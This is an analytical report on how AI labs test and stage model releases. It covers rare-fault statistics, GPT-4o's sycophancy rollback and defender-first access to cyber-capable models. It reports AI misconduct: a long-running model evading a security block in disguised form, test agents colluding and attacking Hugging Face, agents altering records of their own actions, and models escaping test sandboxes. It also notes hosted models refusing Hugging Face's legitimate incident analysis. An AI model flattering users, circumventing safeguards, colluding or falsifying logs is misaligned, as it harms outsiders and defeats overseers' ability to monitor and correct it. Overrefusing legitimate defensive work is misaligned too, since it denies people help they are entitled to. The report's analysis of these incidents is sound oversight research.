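A lab without customers loses their help in finding faults, as well as their money. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can find every fault in advance, and its record since 2025 supports this. But the record also shows that employees can find many of the faults that customers find, and that a model can do serious damage before any customer has used it.

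### How use differs from a test

Users bring tasks that test designers didn't think of. GPT-3's customers, for example, asked for far more open-ended writing than the research datasets of the time contained. Real use can also last much longer than a test conversation, which may end after a few exchanges. A person can talk to the same chatbot every evening for months, and an agent can work on a program for days.

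Some users mean harm. A fraudster who wants a model's help will try hundreds of wordings until one works, and may then share it. A weakness that ordinary people would rarely come across can then become widely exploited within a day.

Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish between the two and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a lab could miss dangerous abilities before release. More realistic tests would help, but a model that recognises even some of them may look safer than it is.

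### One fault in a million conversations

The number of users matters because many faults are rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, at random. A lab that tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 71 times a day.

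| Conversations | Faults expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Test of 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Test of 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| One week with 1% of users (5 million) | 5 | 99% |
| One week with all users (500 million) | 500 | Almost certain |

A test that finds no faults can still miss rare ones. If 10,000 conversations show no fault, the lab can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 million conversations would contain 150,000 faults.

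The table also suggests that a lab can find a rare fault without releasing to the whole public. A week's trial with 1% of users would almost certainly produce the fault, and would expose people to it about five times instead of 500. But a fault can occur without anyone recognising it. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine, for example, may never find out. If one affected user in a hundred complains, five occurrences have only about a 5% chance of producing a complaint. A small trial will reveal such faults only if the lab reviews the conversations itself.

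Testers are more likely to find a particular fault if they look for it, but they have to suspect it first. If a model goes wrong in one in a thousand conversations that mention a certain illness, testers who suspect this can run 10,000 such conversations and will almost certainly find the fault.

Serious faults can be so rare that thousands of test runs miss them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped the test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today. If each incident was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a review of 10,000 runs chosen at random would have had about an 81% chance of finding none. The incidents weren't purely random, because they depended on a mistake in how the test network was set up.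 But real faults often need such a coincidence, which makes them hard to reproduce on purpose.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The fault was common, so sample size can't explain why testing missed it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company used at the time. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model. Safety tests covered mainly the harm a malicious user could do with the model. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and examined their ratings, preferences and usage.

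The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It decided to rely on the test and trial results over the experts' impressions.

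The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user pitched a deliberately absurd business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius. Willison called the flaw "a big story" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and said several journalists were already looking into it.

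By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first users getting the new version and the full reversal.

The A/B test missed the sycophancy, and a larger one would have missed it too. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the updated model partly by the same kind of ratings. People who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both training and testing, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. After the full release, people could describe the problem in their own words and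 compare examples.

A few hundred volunteers who talked to the model and then wrote down what bothered them might have found this fault, though the episode is often treated as proof that only the public can. OpenAI promised something similar, an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the metrics look good.

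OpenAI learned from real use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it could hardly have learned from testing the model. This change made flattery a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described faults it had found in a model before any customer used it. The model, which had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of employees under monitoring, and they ran into behaviour that the existing tests hadn't caught. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way round, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one case it tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and carried on in a disguised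 form after a security check blocked it.

Many safeguards judge one action at a time, and each step in a harmful sequence can look acceptable. Long sessions also give a rare fault more chances to occur. If an agent takes an unwanted step once in 5,000 actions, the fault has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 50 actions and about an 86% chance of appearing in a session of 10,000.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had found that its models got worse at this in long sessions. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

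OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These included a failed attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, which a stricter reviewer might have rated more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. Because the test used known incidents, it can't show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

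OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but this deployment was internal. Employees found the faults without the public's help, and OpenAI could easily pause access because few people had it. The experience therefore supports giving a model to a small group under close watch much more than it supports selling it to everybody.

Some of the evidence came from testing rather than ordinary use. The model that broke out of its restricted environment to publish its nanoGPT trick did so during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's earlier tests had been too short for a model of this kind, and longer ones can reveal at least some of the same behaviour.

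### The attack on Hugging Face

Longer and larger tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

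OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Some agents ran on an unusually persistent internal model. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that couldn't solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but one agent set up a message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't built in this check. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned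 tasks.

Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how the agents would behave as a group. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A single agent started the main message board and hundreds of others followed, whereas a fault that occurs once in a chatbot affects one conversation.

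The investigation's counts are approximate because METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and because its data left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the redactions took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

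Hugging Face was neither a customer of the unreleased model nor a volunteer in a trial. This matters for release strategy because a lab that delays every launch until its research is finished still has to test its systems, and those tests can harm people who have never heard of them. Fewer outsiders would also know the lab's models well enough to recognise where an attack came from.

### The September pause and the new reviews

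OpenAI changed its procedures after the attack, then found a gap in the new procedures. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline still reached a public chatbot on the internet.

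The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said the case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Another assumption, that monitoring would detect a successful attempt, proved correct.

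A drill might have exposed the failed shutdown at no risk to anyone. The gap in the network was harder to find in advance, because the model found it while working on an ordinary research question.

OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, but ChatGPT and the paid API stayed in service. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. Training later restarted without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

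During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November, set out a review each time before access is widened. The details below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

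| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet | Whether teams of its own models can break out |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and tests by outside parties |

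A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, down from more than two hours in September.

The reviews make internal use a formal source of evidence for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI had learned about its long-running model from such use. But employees of an AI lab probably use a model mostly for programming and research, so they could easily miss a fault that affects lonely or distressed people, as many of GPT-4o's users may have been. The second stage also gives the model access to the internet, which exposes outsiders to some risk well before the public release.

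### Do fast releases shorten testing?

Several reports suggest that OpenAI has shortened safety testing to meet launch dates. The company said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

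In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. These reports rely largely on unnamed people, but they agree with each other, and OpenAI didn't deny that testing time had fallen.

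Releases came even faster in 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early in September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later, and GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. A short gap between launches doesn't prove that each model was tested briefly, because a lab can test several at once.

Testers' time is limited, however. Suppose 30 people test a lab's models. If the lab releases a model every eight weeks, each one gets 240 person-weeks of testing, but if it releases one every two weeks, each gets only 60, even if the tests overlap. Automation can make up the difference where a computer can run and mark the tests, but a week of automated testing can't show whether an agent will still follow its instructions after a month.

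The best evidence that testing can catch problems before release is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Test results led OpenAI to stop the launch only weeks before it was due, even though, according to Gangwar, the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

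The faults most likely to get through a hurried test are the ones that take weeks to appear. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were plain enough for OpenAI's tests to catch, so its cancellation doesn't resolve the worry about testing time. OpenAI now says that its stricter demands for evidence slow its releases, according to EconoTimes. Jackson credits the company for the cancellation but argues that a private firm shouldn't be the one to make such a decision.

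In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends partly on how developers test their safeguards and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A requirement would matter most to a lab that wants more time but fears that a rival will overtake it during the delay.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that labs should not decide how long their own testing lasts. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the model for anything except safety tests, even internally. The proposal suggests starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, because problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents take longer to surface. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day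 wait is near the lower end of that range. Both ten and 14 days would have been too short to find the abilities that GPT-4's tester said took two months to discover.

### Which faults a lab can afford to discover in use

Some faults will get through testing, no matter how long it lasts. A lab can accept discovering them through real use if somebody notices them, the lab can reverse them, and the damage in the meantime is small enough to survive.

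People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was easy to see. Agents that break into computer systems can be much harder to spot. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Beijing Business Today reports that two of the companies Anthropic's models reached during tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

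Reports from real use are an unreliable measure of how often AI systems misbehave. A study funded by the UK AI Security Institute found five times as many reports of AI systems deceiving users or evading safeguards in early 2026 as in late 2025, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*. The behaviour may have become more common, but more people were also using agents and watching for it. Reports also leave out the cases that nobody noticed.

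OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers and the previous version was still available. If it had published the weights, anyone could have kept the flattering version. But a rollback doesn't help someone who has already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice. Reversal also gets harder once people depend on a model, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o altogether that August.

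The size of the damage is the hardest condition to judge beforehand. Hugging Face survived the attack in July, and OpenAI and outside researchers learned a great deal from it. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A lab can learn from a fault only if the fault leaves a trace. METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A model that was much better at this could cause more damage than the attack on Hugging Face and leave investigators with records they couldn't trust.

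## Who should get a new model first, and for how long?

A lab that widens access in steps has to choose its first users. The choice is hardest when a model is good at finding flaws in software, because that ability helps both defenders, who repair the flaws, and attackers, who exploit them. Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defenders first in April 2026. Two papers have since modelled this kind of decision mathematically, and they differ on how much a head start helps.

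### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the limited release on 7 April. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

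Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would take fewer precautions, and wanted defenders to repair the most important software first.

Mozilla had the best-known result. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 security bugs in one Firefox release. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had led to 22 fixes in another. The release with 271 fixes came out in April, before the public could use Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, so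 the model's advantage was speed. Mozilla had also built tools to run the model and check its findings, which explains some of the increase.

Repairs went much more slowly elsewhere. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Another 827 were waiting to be reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The count was early and probably missed some fixes, but Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

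Access widened in several steps.

| 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block much security work |
| 9 June | Vetted partners | Mythos 5, without those safeguards |
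| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning tool | The results of Mythos 5 scans, but not the model itself |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass checks, including individuals | Newer Mythos models, at three levels of access |

Anthropic said when it first described the Mythos class that wider access would depend on better safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Fable 5 nine weeks later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

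The August step added a kind of access that Solaiman's release scale doesn't include. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions, so a malicious customer has little chance of steering it towards an attack.

### A game with three players

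*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such a release as a Stackelberg game, in which a lab moves first and a defender and an adversary respond. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds and involves one to three flaws.

1. The lab commits to a window of W weeks. During the window the defender has the new model and the adversary has only the previous one. Afterwards both have the new model.
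2. Each week, each side makes one move on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary has to find the flaw and prepare an attack. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also work backwards from it.
3. An attempt at a step succeeds with probability κ (kappa), which depends on the step and on the model that side is using. After a failure, the side can try again the next week. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds.
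4. An adversary that is ready can attack every week. Each attack does damage d, set at 1, multiplied by the share of users who haven't installed a patch. Once a patch ships, a further share ρ (rho) of all users, set at 11%, installs it each week, so full protection takes about nine more weeks.
5. Solving the game backwards from the last week gives each side's best strategy and the defender's expected welfare, u. This is a negative number, because it counts damage and a small cost for each of the defender's moves.
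6. The lab chooses the window with the highest payoff, U = u − cℓ. Here ℓ is the number of weeks the adversary goes without the new model, and c is the lab's cost for each of those weeks.

A public release means W = 0. Under an embargo, neither side gets the new model during the 48 weeks. Anything in between is a pre-release.

The adversary has fewer steps to complete, so it tends to finish first if both sides have the same model. The paper estimates that in a given week Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw, 31% of writing a patch, 37% of testing it and 26% of preparing an attack. For Opus 4.6 the figures are 22%, 24%, 29% and 14%. A step with a 31% chance takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with one week for shipping, gives the following times.

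| Policy | Defender ships a patch | Adversary is ready | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release (both have Mythos Preview) | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Adversary, by 3.1 weeks |
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Adversary, by 1.5 weeks |
| Long pre-release (only the defender has Mythos Preview) | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

These averages leave out attacks that start from a patch. The full game includes them and leads to the same conclusion, that the defender benefits from having a better model than the adversary but gains very little when both improve together. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. If the adversary stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

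Landolt and colleagues then solved the game for four pairs of successive models. To allow for uncertainty, they varied the estimates at random 150 times for each pair. The results below are for a single flaw, and the ranges leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the draws.

| From the old model to the new one | Draws in which a pre-release is best | Median window in weeks | Welfare gain over public release | Fewer attacks |
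|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 (8–36) | 4.06 | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 (9–25) | 2.94 | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 (2–15) | 1.31 | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 (9–15) | 2.17 | 23% |

With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, which raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release. The paper counts each week of delay as a loss of 0.05 to the lab, so the lab loses 1.2 over 24 weeks and the net gain is 2.28. Under an embargo, the lab would lose 2.4 and the defender would gain no advantage over the adversary.

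The finding that a pre-release helps the defender is almost an assumption, because whatever the adversary gains in this game, the defender loses, and a longer window only keeps the adversary on a weaker model for longer. The calculation is more useful for showing how large the benefit is and when delay outweighs it. But the point at which delay outweighs the benefit depends on c, which nobody has measured. The researchers chose 0.05 from the range in which the lab faces a real choice. If delay cost the lab enough, its best policy would be to release the model to everyone at once.

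### Can a lab keep a model among defenders?

In the game, the lab knows who the defenders are. In practice, a tester whom a company hires to break into its own systems needs much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company now tries to tell them apart. Individuals show government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations that want help with offensive testing must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or published research, and can have at most 75 approved users. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government.

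Because checking someone's identity doesn't show what they will do with the model, Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data for monitoring. The checks also delay access, and defenders have no head start while they wait. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications in two days and those from offensive testers in two weeks, but says the testers are currently waiting longer.

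The game also assumes that nobody outside the chosen group gets the model during the window. That assumption failed for Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They went on using it, though reportedly not for security work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

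Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. If each participating organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A lab that widens its programme to protect more software therefore also raises the risk that the window will end early. Hosted access limits the harm, because the lab can cut off an intruder once it notices.

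To estimate κ, Landolt and colleagues gave five instances of GPT-5.1 different expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had each estimate weekly success rates from benchmark results and developers' own reports. The random draws reflect how much the five disagreed, so they won't show a mistake that all five make. Such shared mistakes are likely because all five are the same model.

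A modest error in the estimates could erase the defender's lead under a pre-release. If Opus 4.6 has a 20% weekly chance of preparing an attack, rather than 14%, the adversary would be ready after 9.5 weeks on average, before the defender ships a patch at 10.2 weeks. A pre-release would still be better for the defender than a public release, under which the adversary would need only 7.1 weeks.

A more serious problem is that the game has at most three flaws, and going from one to two doubled the length of the best window. Anthropic's partners found thousands, and the open-source maintainers had hundreds waiting. The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the adversary has got and work on the most urgent flaw first, which no real maintainer can do.

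Finally, the game has only one lab, so the adversary can't get a comparable model from anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale by June, performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its hacking tests. Anthropic's window may have lost much of its value before Anthropic decided to end it.

### Whom does withholding delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays each group only until it finds an adequate substitute. A well-funded adversary might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders with little money often can't do any of these, so withholding may delay them more than the people the lab is worried about.

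Commey writes λ (lambda) for the rate at which a group finds substitutes. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose a criminal group needs six months on average (λ = 2), while the volunteers who maintain a small software library need two years (λ = 0.5). A year after a lab withholds its model, the criminals have an 86% chance of having something as good, and the volunteers 39%.

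Releasing the model at the start would have raised both groups' chances to 100%. On this measure, release helps the defenders more, because the volunteers would have gained 61 percentage points and the criminals 14.

But the measure covers access but not harm. If the model is five times as useful to the criminals as to the volunteers, release adds 5 × 0.135 = 0.68 units of capability for the criminals and 0.61 for the volunteers, which reverses the result. Amateurs who would never have found a substitute also get the full benefit of a release, and withholding the model does delay them.

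The same approach can estimate the value of a head start. The chosen defenders benefit only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. The chance that they succeed is μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversary's rate, and τ (tau) is the length of the head start in years. The table uses the criminal group from the example and compares fast defenders with slow ones.

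| Length of window | Defenders need three months on average | Defenders need a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 43% | 13% |
| 24 weeks | 62% | 25% |
| 1 year | 67% | 32% |
| No end | 67% | 33% |

Extending the window from nine weeks to 24 helps considerably, but lengthening it beyond that adds little, because by then the adversary has usually found another model. Slow defenders with a year do worse than fast ones with nine weeks. A lab may therefore protect people better by paying for patches than by offering a longer window. Anthropic moved in this direction in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), saying it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

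Commey also compares four policies for society as a whole across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanent controlled access in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%. These figures don't show how likely each policy is to be right. The share for controlled access rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one.

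The two papers seem to give different advice mainly because Landolt and colleagues assume the lab decides when the adversary gets the new model. Commey's assumption is closer to the 2026 market, where several companies reach similar abilities within months of each other. But nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes, so Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a lab needs to find out than for deciding what it should do.

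### Why open weights end the staging

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 gave many people a substitute for American labs' models. DeepSeek published the weights the day it announced the model, along with six smaller versions that needed less hardware, so American labs no longer controlled who could use a capable reasoning model.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in two stages. It opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 took about nine months. Moonshot's hosted service was open to the public, so defenders got no head start. If Moonshot had reserved those eleven days for the fast defenders in the example, they would have had an 11% chance of protecting themselves in time.

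Publishing Kimi K3's weights didn't let everybody use it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A government agency or a large criminal organisation could get that many chips more easily than the volunteers in the example could.

After Moonshot published the weights, it could no longer monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that safety tests also lose much of their value at that point, because others can alter the weights and share a version the lab never tested. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Testing the original therefore gives a lab little information about the altered version. The check before publishing weights is the last one that can make a difference, so it needs stronger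 evidence than the earlier checks.

Safeguards on open weights can still be useful. Commey points out that experts can remove them but casual users may not bother. Whether they are worth having depends on how much misuse they prevent and how much they obstruct legitimate work.

Open weights also help defenders whom a hosted service turns away. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, its staff first asked hosted models to analyse the attackers' activity. According to Commey, the models refused because the records contained real attack material. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the records private. Verified access to the hosted models could have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

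A lab that delays its public release can't stop others from releasing similar models. Commey cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, open weights of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. The lag roughly limits how long any lab's staged release can protect people.

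### The government's turn

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order states it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it.

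Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power and issued an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to 9to5Mac, and switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government gave no public account detailed enough for outsiders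 to judge who was right.

The government then decided who would get the models back first. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

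OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement before launching GPT-5.6. It had not planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, but agreed to start with a small group of US organisations that the White House had approved. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so other developers and the public can't see what it requires.

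Government access before release could still be useful. Officials can test a model for dangers that its developer has a commercial reason to overlook, and can warn the operators of critical systems. But 30 days is long enough only for some testing and too short for most repairs. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs ten weeks on average to ship a patch.

Governments also use software flaws for espionage. An agency with early access might keep secret some of the flaws it finds, leaving everyone else exposed. Neither formal model includes a player that both defends and attacks.

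The June order worked because Anthropic hosted both models. No government could have withdrawn Kimi K3 in the same way after 27 July. RANE warns that American restrictions could slow domestic companies and help Chinese competitors. If customers moved to open-weight models as a result, the government would have less control over what they used.

### Large firms and allies

The first users tend to be organisations that are already powerful, whoever chooses them. All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also investors in Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them compete with smaller firms that had to wait. Anthropic was also open about the political side, describing the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its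 allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

The strongest argument for this choice is that a few organisations maintain software that nearly everyone uses. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a user in Lagos gets the same update as a user in New York. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a lab can supervise only 200 users, it is reasonable to choose them by how many people they protect.

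Yet that rule leaves out software that only a few people use. A Firefox update does not protect a regional hospital's own records system. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 organisations in the programme in June were at most 0.1% of that number. Commey argues that the benefit of a wider range of defenders goes beyond their number, because they look after different programs and work in different languages and countries.

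Access can also depend on nationality rather than need. Under the June directive, a hospital's security team in Canada lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and its government. US institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Toh and Jain propose that regulators, rather than labs, decide who gets access to the most capable models. A national regulator might avoid a lab's commercial bias, but it could introduce a national bias, as the June directive showed.

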